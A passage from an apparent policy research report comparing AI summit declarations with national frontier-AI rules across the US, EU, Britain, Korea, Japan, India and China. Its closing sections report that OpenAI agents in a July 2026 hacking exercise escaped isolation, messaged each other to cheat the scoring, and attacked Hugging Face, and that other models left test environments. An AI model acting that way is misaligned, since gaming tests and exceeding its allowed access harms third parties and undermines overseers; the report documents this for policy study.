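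Britain gave a different reason. In BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson agreed with much of the statement but found that it lacked enough "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. In a July letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated this almost word for word and added that Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. According to PYMNTS, a British government source also objected to specific language that Britain had been unable to amend.

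None of the three explanations fits this objection well. On the displacement view, safety clauses lapse because nobody in the negotiations argues for them, yet Britain, a major participant, complained that the text said too little about the closely related subject of security. On the interests view, governments refuse texts that ask too much of them, but Britain said this one offered too little. The continuity view allows for security work in other channels, but it treats a broad agenda as a way to gain signatures, and here the broad agenda lost one. Britain objected to the statement's content, and no version of the three views predicted that a government would reject an innovation-framed text for neglecting security.

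Britain may have had other reasons besides the one it gave. Tasioulas and colleagues think it also wanted to align strategically with the United States. Downing Street denied this and told the BBC that the decision was about "our own national interest". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with.

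Britain's later behaviour counts somewhat against its official account of why it refused to sign the Paris text. A year after Paris, it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less on national security and no clearer plan for global governance. A government that cared mainly about security language should have found New Delhi harder to sign than Paris. The United States also endorsed New Delhi, and across the summit series the two countries signed the same texts and refused the same one. Five texts are very few, however, and shared interests might produce that record without any coordination.

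Britain renamed its institute days after the summit, which suggests that its interest in security was real. Ministers could have had that concern and also preferred not to sign without Washington. The late footnote on civil uses can only have made signing less attractive, since it narrowed the statement when Britain wanted more on national security.

### The New Delhi drafts

The record for New Delhi is much shorter. On 15 January 2026, EU officials circulated a notice that the Commission intended to enter discussions on a declaration. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) lists the notice for a meeting a week later. The earliest draft to surface is dated 10 February, nine days before leaders gathered. Its cover page, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), calls it "revised", so at least one version came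 before it.

The 10 February text already lacked the words "risk" and "safety", and its passage on secure and trusted AI is the same as in the final declaration. The note that the Council of the European Union sent to delegations three days later has the same text. Before publication, editors corrected some English, changing "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "will work to fostering" to "will work to foster", but they did not change the commitments.

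The declaration was still published late. *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (AFP, in Arab News, 2026) reports that delegates were waiting for it on Saturday 21 February, a day after they had expected it. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that it had more than seventy signatories and that he hoped to pass eighty. The text barely changed, so the delay was probably about signatures rather than wording. Leaders in New Delhi were deciding whether to endorse a finished text, and any argument over safety had taken place earlier or not at all.

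The declaration's contents suggest that the drafters had American preferences in mind. It avoids existential risk, does not name the United Nations, and treats AI's use of energy and natural resources as a question of efficiency. American officials reportedly objected to these three subjects in Paris, and this time the United States signed. India may have arrived at the same wording for its own reasons, such as wanting to recruit as many governments as possible. Still, the interests view would lead us to expect both a draft that met the known conditions of a reluctant United States and the American signature that followed.

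A later meeting in the same city, in September 2026, offers a comparison without the United States. India hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia and China. Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, reports that their declaration recognised AI risks and called for both access to AI and safety. He criticises it for treating safety as one item in a list alongside innovation and growth, and for asking for no restraint on frontier development. It would score one at most on frontier risk. But India, which had published a declaration without the word "safety" in February, accepted the word in September, when the United States was absent. However, safety may have been harder to leave out by then, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's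 systems.

Drafts from January would be better evidence than any of these comparisons. By 10 February the working group's AI Safety Commons had apparently become the "Trusted AI Commons". If a January draft used the original name and a delegation asked for the change, that would directly support the interests view, and the delegation's identity would show whose interests mattered. If Indian officials made the change before consulting anyone, they may have been adapting to the summit's theme, which is closer to displacement. If the technical plan for the platform stayed the same under both names, that would support continuity, whoever chose the new one.

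### Which links in the displacement argument hold

Innovation framing would displace safety commitments through a chain of events, and the evidence is stronger for the middle of that chain than for the start. The organisers of the Paris summit kept safety off the main programme, as the lack of follow-up on company frameworks and the sessions in outside hotels show. Drafters also clearly reuse earlier texts, as the Japanese technology deal and the trade treaties show.

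The first link, that a title about growth leads to control by economic ministries, looks weaker. A foreign ministry and a technology ministry led the Paris working group on governance, whose work included safety frameworks. That group may not have drafted the leaders' statement, so this evidence isn't conclusive. But nobody has shown that finance or trade officials took over the drafting at Paris or New Delhi.

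Displacement also implies that safety clauses are never proposed, or lapse because nobody defends them. At Paris, drafters wrote a monitoring promise and then weakened it. They may have done so because someone deliberately objected, which the interests view would explain better, or because officials who no longer saw the subject as central trimmed it as a matter of routine. Austria's comments and the other delegations' replies might settle which it was.

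The causal claim assumes that the same officials would have accepted more safety content under a different title, and no negotiating record tests this. The British and Canadian texts of 2026 come closest, but Britain and Canada wrote one of them without other governments. A proper test would need either a single negotiation in which the participants changed only the title, or two groups of similar officials drafting the same agreement from different statements of purpose. Researchers could run the second test as an exercise with former negotiators.

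## Whether international texts predict domestic rules

It is easier to test whether international texts predict domestic rules than whether they cause them, because testing prediction requires no drafts or negotiating records. A researcher would check whether governments that sign texts framed around innovation go on to regulate lightly, whatever the reason. This requires a dated list of domestic rules and some knowledge of what each government was doing before it signed.

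### The outcome and the dates

The outcome is whether domestic rules require developers to test their models, report incidents or take measures against frontier risk. In the table below, "binding" means a legal duty on developers, and "partial" means a legal duty that covers only some companies or part of the subject. "Voluntary" covers guidance, agreements that companies can decline, and testing by a government body that has no legal powers.

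The table's labels are generous on incident reporting because they count a legal duty on developers as binding even if it lacks a deadline. Schwab and colleagues divide a working duty into four elements: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline and a penalty for failing to report. Of the 27 reporting provisions in their twenty jurisdictions, only three have both a deadline and a penalty. Two of those are in EU law, and the third applies to Brazilian courts.

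The dates are when governments adopted rules, because adoption shows what a government had decided. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, but legislators had passed them in March 2024. Using the later date would make it look as though the EU had responded to the summit's innovation-framed text by regulating strictly.

| Government | Texts signed first | Domestic decision | Testing | Incident reporting | Frontier risk |
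|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Trade agreements | Executive Order 14110, October 2023; repealed January 2025 | Partial | None | Binding |
| United States, 2026 | Bletchley, Seoul, New Delhi, technology deals, Pax Silica | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Voluntary | None | Voluntary |
| California and New York | None | SB 53, September 2025; RAISE Act, December 2025 | Partial | Binding | Binding |
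| Britain | Bletchley, Seoul, two US memoranda, Pax Silica, New Delhi | No frontier law by June 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Canada | Trade agreements, Hiroshima code, Bletchley, Seoul | AI bill lapsed, January 2025 | Voluntary | None | Voluntary |
| European Union | Hiroshima code, Bletchley | AI Act, March 2024 | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| South Korea | Korea–Singapore, Bletchley, Seoul | AI Basic Act, December 2024 | Partial | Voluntary | Binding |
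| Japan | Trade agreements, Hiroshima code, Bletchley, Seoul, Paris | AI Promotion Act, May 2025 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| India | Bletchley, Seoul ministers' statement, Paris, TRUST | AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | Voluntary | Partial | Voluntary |
| China | Trade agreements | Generative AI measures, 2023; incident rules followed in 2025 | Partial | Partial | Voluntary |

The table omits the Council of Europe's convention, although several of these governments have signed it. Eight jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample negotiated or signed the convention, but none took on a duty specific to general-purpose models by doing so.

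### The United States

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the order required developers of systems more advanced than any then existing to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. American officials then endorsed the Bletchley clause on frontier risks, which committed the United States to less than the order already required at home.

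President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new order directed officials to remove barriers to AI development and write a plan for American leadership, which the White House published that July as the AI Action Plan. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, count more than 90 actions in the plan, covering innovation, infrastructure, government adoption and international policy. The technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea, which came two to three months later, were partly a way to carry out the plan's international section.

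This sequence favours the interests view. In both 2023 and 2025, the government settled its domestic policy first and then signed texts that resembled it. Someone who used the signed texts, which were all about safety, to forecast American rules in late 2024 would have missed the repeal.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It is harder to classify because its opening section attributes American success to refusing "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", while a later section creates a process for examining the most capable models before release.

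Under the order, officials develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, whom the company and the government select together. The order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

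Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing, and that the only evaluation purpose it states for access is identifying covered models. NIST is only consulted, and it is unclear how the new process connects to CAISI's own agreements with developers. Measuring a model's ability to hack counts as safety testing here because hacking is a dangerous ability, but the benchmark does not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

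The order also establishes a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws, but it does not require developers to report incidents involving their own models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new avenue of attack. The Pax Silica declaration, which has no testing clause, combines innovation and security in a similar way.

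Someone who relied on the Pax Silica and New Delhi texts would therefore have underestimated what the United States did at home. The domestic decision also came first again, with the 2026 order preceding the G7 leaders' statement on frontier models by about two weeks. However, that order is much weaker than the 2023 order Trump repealed, because it let developers decline to take part, while the earlier one required them to report.

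### American states

U.S. states provide a comparison because they signed none of these texts. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and takes effect in 2027.

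Neither law simply orders developers to test. SB 53 requires them to disclose what they do, so a company with a weak testing programme mainly risks embarrassment, or a penalty if it breaks its published promises. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison with the EU's act, which found that SB 53 does not require developers to report near misses and has no way to combine related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold.

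In GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) argues that the state laws look deliberately coordinated. Illinois added a law on audits on 6 July 2026, and the three states share definitions, scope and core duties. He thinks the result is surprisingly close to the EU's approach, even as the Trump administration tries to override state rules. The United States thus has light federal rules and stricter state ones, and the international texts its diplomats signed do not distinguish between a company in California and one in Texas.

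CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This fits the interests view, since legislators required roughly what the largest companies were already doing. The summits could still have influenced these laws indirectly. Companies promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and California later made publishing them compulsory. But some companies already had frameworks before Seoul, so the summit may only have spread a practice that legislators would have found anyway.

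### Britain and Canada

Britain hosted the summit framed most around safety, but it still has no law on frontier AI. Its domestic policy already leaned towards growth before the summit. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a "pro-innovation" white paper, arguing that specific rules for foundation models would be premature. A few days before the summit, Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", but conceded that companies should not be left "marking their own homework".

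Labour went further in opposition. Its 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative plans, included a weaker version of the promise, but no bill followed. In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests ministers may have feared losing investment, especially from American companies that could easily move elsewhere.

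By May 2026 the government's legislative programme no longer included the promise. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, found plans for laws on cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition, but none for AI itself. The government did propose a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies try out AI tools with fewer safeguards under controlled conditions, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*. Such trials, known as regulatory sandboxes, mainly help a product reach the market.

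The order of events counts against displacement. Starmer had begun to retreat from legislation by January 2025, shortly before he refused to sign the Paris statement and eight months before Britain signed the technology deal with the United States. An innovation-framed international text could not have caused that retreat. Concern about investment is a better explanation, which supports the interests view.

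The British institute is evidence of continuity. The government kept it under a new name and it went on testing models, although companies choose which models to submit and the institute has no statutory powers. It isn't clear how much the summit contributed. The government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce before it announced the summit, shifted the taskforce's focus to safety in June 2023, and converted it into the institute that November. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the British part of the "Bletchley effect" was shallow, because most of the money and staff were already in place.

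Canada's experience is similar. Its government's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament was prorogued (formally suspended) in January 2025, according to Faveri and colleagues. Canada had opened its own safety institute two months earlier. It had endorsed the safety-framed texts from both Bletchley and Seoul, and a forecast based on them would have been right to expect an institute but wrong to expect a law.

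Politicians may find an institute easier to create because it imposes no requirements on companies. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government preferred to regulate by sector because it wanted to commercialise AI. The expert also said the national voluntary code had little influence because the main frontier developers had not signed it. Eleven jurisdictions in the study's sample have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

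### The European Union

The EU has the strictest rules, and the summits had little influence on them. The European Parliament added general-purpose systems to the draft AI Act in June 2023, before the Bletchley summit. Negotiators then added a category for models with systemic risk. The summit may have encouraged them, but they were already amending a law that the Commission had proposed in 2021.

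Article 55 of the act covers all three safety commitments. Developers of models with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing (red-teaming), assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even these duties leave developers considerable control. The act does not require an outside tester, so a company can test its own model. The detailed guidance, which covers weapons uplift and loss of control, is in a Code of Practice that binds only the companies that sign it. The act sets no fixed deadline for incident reports under Article 55, although the code adds one for its signatories.

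In February 2025 the EU signed the Paris statement, which scores zero on testing and incident reporting, and in June 2026 it joined Pax Silica. Neither step removed the duties that the EU's own law places on frontier models, so a zero score for an international text is a poor guide to what a government requires at home.

The Digital Omnibus, a law amending several parts of the AI Act, is better evidence for displacement. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, nine months after the Paris summit, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It gives companies 16 more months to meet the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and 12 more for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

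*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, argues that it is misleading to say only that the AI Act was delayed. The amendments did not roll back any duty that already applied, including those for general-purpose AI models, which had by then applied for almost a year. They also increased the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten.

The amendments did change how those duties are implemented. Schwab and colleagues note that legislators removed the Commission's power to extend a code of practice to companies that had not signed it, which makes the code harder to turn into general law. This weakens the system slightly. Legislators also made some providers report incidents directly to the AI Office rather than through national authorities, which makes the system simpler and perhaps faster.

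The delay followed an innovation-framed text and left the rules weaker than earlier policy suggested, as displacement predicts. But the delay also had other reasons. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that the act depends on technical standards, and those for high-risk systems were late. The EU also kept the rules closest to frontier risk and postponed rules on everyday uses, although the Paris statement had not favoured one over the other. The interests view fits the whole record better, because the EU protected frontier rules it had designed before the summits and eased the part that troubled its own industry most.

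The AI Act has also spread through an existing treaty, a route that the summits lack. Bologa reports in *Burying the Brussels Effect* that Norway is incorporating the Act into national law, while Switzerland is wary of adding similar requirements. Norway, unlike Switzerland, belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members have a treaty obligation to adopt most single-market rules. The binding text that predicts domestic AI rules in this case is a market treaty from the 1990s that does not cover AI.

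Elsewhere, the act has inspired more bills than laws. According to Schwab and colleagues, bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would require AI providers to carry out assessments, but none had passed by July 2026. All four countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Two Chilean experts did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form, because universities, companies and civil society had all opposed the government's version at hearings and the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported it.

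### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan come closest to a controlled comparison. Both are rich American allies with large technology companies. Both endorsed the summit texts from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, joined Pax Silica at its launch, and signed technology deals with the United States on the same presidential trip in October 2025. Their AI laws still differ considerably.

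Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after Seoul hosted the second summit, and the act took effect in January 2026. Companies must assess and manage risks, with further safety duties for models above a training-compute threshold. These duties cover both developers and the businesses that use their models. Schwab and colleagues identify Korea and the EU as the only jurisdictions in their sample to have legislated binding duties on general-purpose AI providers.

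The act does not name any catastrophic danger, such as weapons uplift, or create a channel for reporting serious incidents. The only Korean reporting rule is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, under which companies should alert their supervisor if an AI incident could threaten the wider system. In mid-2026, officials were consulting on a further rule for the most powerful models.

It is less clear whether Korean developers must have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues state in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers, but their detailed findings list Article 30 of the Korean act as such a duty. The table's "partial" reflects that uncertainty. The fines are also very small for a frontier developer. The act as passed caps them at 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at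 least a year before imposing any.

Japan's Diet passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, officials rely on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure rather than penalties on companies. The system still has some force, as a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The government also uses its purchasing power. A 2026 guideline requires its generative AI suppliers to show that they have tested a system before release and again after a major update, and requires public bodies to report AI incidents within government.

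The near-identical US deals and the summit texts could not explain the difference between Korean and Japanese law, because each country had chosen its law before it signed its US deal. Korea's Basic Act took effect on schedule despite the deal's promise to reduce burdens on technology companies, and Japan had preferred guidance to penalties for years. Both cases therefore support the interests view, though Japan's also supports continuity, because testing continues there under a procurement rule.

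Leading an international safety process does not predict a domestic safety law. Britain convened Bletchley, Japan led the G7's Hiroshima Process and Korea co-hosted Seoul with Britain, but only Korea went on to pass binding duties for developers. The summit's prestige may have contributed to Korea's law, since hosting gives ministers a reason to show results. But the Korean parliament had been working on AI bills for several years, so the summit may have affected the timing more than the decision.

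### India and China

India's domestic rules cover incident reporting better than any international text it has signed. Schwab and colleagues found five Indian provisions on the subject, more than in any other jurisdiction outside the EU. Most use existing channels. For example, CERT-In, the national cyber-emergency team, requires notice of certain incidents within six hours, and these now include attacks that use AI. Under rules from 2026, online platforms must also report some offences or lose legal protection for what their users post, but none of these duties applies to the company that built the model.

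India's 2025 AI Governance Guidelines are voluntary, but they call for human approval before an AI system takes critical autonomous actions. The government published them before the New Delhi summit, whose declaration never mentions risk. Indian officials therefore already had language on human control when they left it out of a text intended for about ninety governments. This supports the view that safety work continued in India despite its absence from the declaration, although the guidelines are much weaker than a law.

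China's generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, three months before it signed its first summit text at Bletchley. They require companies whose services could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The assessments deal largely with content, including political content, so they overlap only partly with tests for dangerous abilities. A government-backed AI safety framework from September 2025 discusses weapons misuse and loss of control, but it is only guidance.

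Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The rule would cover a major breach of an AI service, but it might not cover a chatbot that helped a user design a toxin without disrupting any network. The 2023 measures clearly support the interests view. The 2025 reporting rule came after the Bletchley and Paris texts, but neither has a clause on incident reporting, so a forecast based on them would have missed the rule.

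### Ten domestic decisions

These cases allow a rough test of whether international texts predict domestic rules. For ten domestic decisions, the table below shows whether the most recent text the government had signed, excluding the rights convention, included safety in its purpose. If the texts do predict domestic rules, only the first five decisions should impose binding duties on developers.

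| Most recent text | Domestic decision | Binding duties on developers afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley (safety) | EU passes the AI Act, March 2024 | Yes |
| Seoul (mixed) | Britain promises a frontier law, July 2024, and introduces none | No |
| Seoul (mixed) | South Korea passes the AI Basic Act, December 2024 | Yes |
| Seoul (mixed) | Canada's AI bill lapses, January 2025 | No |
| Seoul (mixed) | United States repeals the 2023 order, January 2025 | No |
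| Paris (innovation) | Japan passes the AI Promotion Act, May 2025 | No |
| Paris (innovation) | India publishes voluntary guidelines, 2025 | No |
| New Delhi (innovation) | Britain omits an AI bill from its programme, May 2026 | No |
| New Delhi (innovation) | United States creates voluntary access, June 2026 | No |
| Pax Silica (innovation and security) | EU amends the AI Act and keeps frontier duties, July 2026 | Yes |

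Binding duties followed two of the five texts that include safety in their purpose and one of the five that do not. Chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the forecast half the time. Of the C(10, 3) = 120 ways to distribute three binding outcomes among the ten texts, 50 put exactly two in the safety group and 10 put all three there.

The forecast gets six of the ten cases right, but always predicting no binding duties would get seven. Among the governments that appear twice, the EU had binding duties both times, and Britain and the United States had none both times, whatever they had most recently signed. The government making the decision was a better predictor than the frame. The American case needs a caveat, though, because Biden's order was binding until a new president repealed it.

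This test covers only ten decisions, and choosing them took judgment. Another analyst might leave out a bill that never appeared or add a Chinese rule. The frame and the date also change together here, as they did in the comparison of texts, but the association is too weak for that to matter much.

The same is true of Bletchley in the larger sample that Schwab and colleagues studied. Counting France and Germany under the EU, whose law binds them, leaves 18 separate jurisdictions, and 15 of them signed the declaration. Only two impose a binding evaluation duty on developers, if Korea's counts, and both signed. But two jurisdictions drawn at random would both be signatories with probability 15/18 × 14/17, or about 0.69. So many governments interested in AI signed Bletchley that signing does little to distinguish the few that legislated from the rest.

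### What published studies have tested

No published statistical study appears to have tested whether the AI agreements a government signs predict its later safety rules. The nearest, *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, July 2026), instead examines national readiness for AI using an index of 193 countries. It also includes an event study, which compares countries before and after their first national AI strategy.

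The outcomes in Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues' time-based tests included digital government services and broadband access but not testing or incident reporting. The estimated effects were small and statistically uncertain, so the researchers make no causal claim. The result suggests some caution about expecting any single policy document to change a government's behaviour within a few years, but a strategy that a government writes for itself differs from an agreement with other states.

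Broad strategies would also be a poor measure of domestic rules, because nearly all of them share the same broad aims. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) coded 74 national strategies and found support for national AI research in 71 and a principle of ethical use in 68. A government can endorse both aims and still have no rule on testing. A Cambridge project described in the Bennett School's *The politics of AI governance* is more relevant, because it examines why some governments turn broad principles into concrete commitments and others do not.

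A proper study could adapt the event-study method. In a simple version,

*rule*<sub>it</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> + β*signed*<sub>it</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

Here *rule* measures the strength of government *i*'s domestic safety rules in year *t*, and *signed* is one after the government has joined a text and zero before. The term α accounts for everything about a country that stays the same over time, such as Japan's preference for guidance, and λ accounts for whatever affects all countries in a given year, such as a new generation of models. The coefficient β measures how much more signatories' rules changed than other governments' rules did.

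Summits make β hard to estimate. Most signatories join on the same day, and hosts invite governments that already care about AI, so non-signatories are a poor comparison group. Von Stein's correction for selection would help only if researchers could find something that affects which countries sign but not what they later legislate. Geography might qualify, since hosts often want every region represented, but they also invite countries they consider important.

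The outcome measure would also need to be broader, because binding duties on developers are so rare that a study limited to them would have almost nothing to explain. Bills introduced, provisions adopted and powers granted to testing institutes would provide more variation. Schwab and colleagues have collected much of the necessary data, including confirmed cases in which a jurisdiction has no rule, but their dataset is a snapshot from 30 July 2026. To tell whether signatories had changed more than other governments, researchers would need to reconstruct earlier years or repeat the survey after the next few summits.

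## Whether incidents and elections predict domestic rules better

In the ten domestic decisions, the identity of the government predicted the outcome better than the framing of its last agreement. But a government's record cannot predict when it will change course. A serious accident or a lost election might be a better predictor, because either could lead ministers to accept testing or incident reporting that they had left out of every recent text they signed.

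Britain and the United States make a useful test because both had endorsed the New Delhi declaration and joined Pax Silica, and neither text scores above one on any safety commitment. In June 2026, a forecaster with only those two texts would have expected little new safety policy from either government.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large set of exercises to measure how well its AI agents could hack software. Some of the exercises were mistakenly made impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to leave each other messages and began to look for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which they recognised was outside their assigned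 tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the exercises were scored.

METR, a research institute OpenAI invited to investigate, published its findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. Until then the public had believed that one or two agents carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Policies from early August may therefore have been responses to what looked like a much smaller incident.

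The investigation also shows the limits of voluntary disclosure. OpenAI chose which dates the researchers would cover and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from letting researchers in. Investigators with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about that.

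### American measures that predate July

The first American measure after the break-in was a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported its completion on 4 August. The break-in cannot have prompted the framework, because President Trump had ordered it on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, and officials finished it by the deadline.

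An earlier event, Anthropic's April announcement of its Mythos model, is a better candidate. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in the administration's attitude to that announcement and the model's unprecedented cyber abilities. Officials had spent the previous months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the June order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a more cautious approach, although the administration also presents both documents as speeding up AI adoption.

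Mythos was a new capability, not an accident. The difference matters because a government can see a model that hacks well as both an asset and a threat, and the June order covered hacking ability without mentioning models that misbehave. Events had therefore begun to change American policy before the break-in, but diplomacy continued in the other direction. Three weeks after the order, American officials signed the AI Opportunity statement, which has no safety commitments. CSIS also noticed international meetings turning to investment and adoption while new capabilities renewed attention to risk.

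In Congress, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte had released a draft law on 4 June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, ten days after METR's study period ended. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the framework behind the June draft, so the break-in may have sped up the bill but did not prompt it.

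### From the White House accord to the audit deadlines

The measures that followed in the autumn are easier to connect with the break-in. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) during training and use, including for biological, chemical and cyber risks. An internal team at each company would check these controls, an outside auditor would assess whether they worked, and an independent board committee would oversee the results.

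The companies are to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, a clause that closely matches what happened in July. Mascellino connects the wording with a series of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that models had gone beyond their test environments. This is the best evidence that incidents influenced the content of American policy, because the earlier concern about Mythos gave officials reason to test hacking skills but less reason to ask for controls on a model's own conduct.

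The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories acknowledged, however, that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of its leaders, is to build a system through which companies warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force's first case was an Anthropic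 test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

This is a bigger change than the August tests because neither the June order nor the published bilateral texts contained a request for such reports from developers. A forecaster relying on those texts would not have predicted the commitment that changed most.

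By December the accord had deadlines for each company to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor (31 December) and to have minimum standards for its controls in place (31 January 2027). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that no deadline applies to the auditors' work. A company could therefore meet the December auditor deadline by signing a contract. Michael Kratsios, who had signed the innovation-framed technology deal with Japan a year earlier, attended the meeting that produced the deadlines, so the same official can evidently work on both innovation and safety.

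The president's own statements were less consistent. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The two remarks are compatible if he meant voluntary guardrails, the kind his administration had created.

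California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). An incident can therefore lead to legal consequences without a new statute. However, eight state attorneys general had already sued OpenAI in October over a different issue, alleged harm to children, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

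### The bills in Congress

Concern about AI spread through Congress faster than legislation advanced. In mid-September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Two days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

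*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that existed by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none is law.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
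| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release | No Republican sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can block release and limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. None of the December proposals, including the revised Act, overrides stronger state laws. This change made the bill more acceptable to supporters of state regulation, but Obernolte, the leading Republican on the July version, had not formally joined the revised one.

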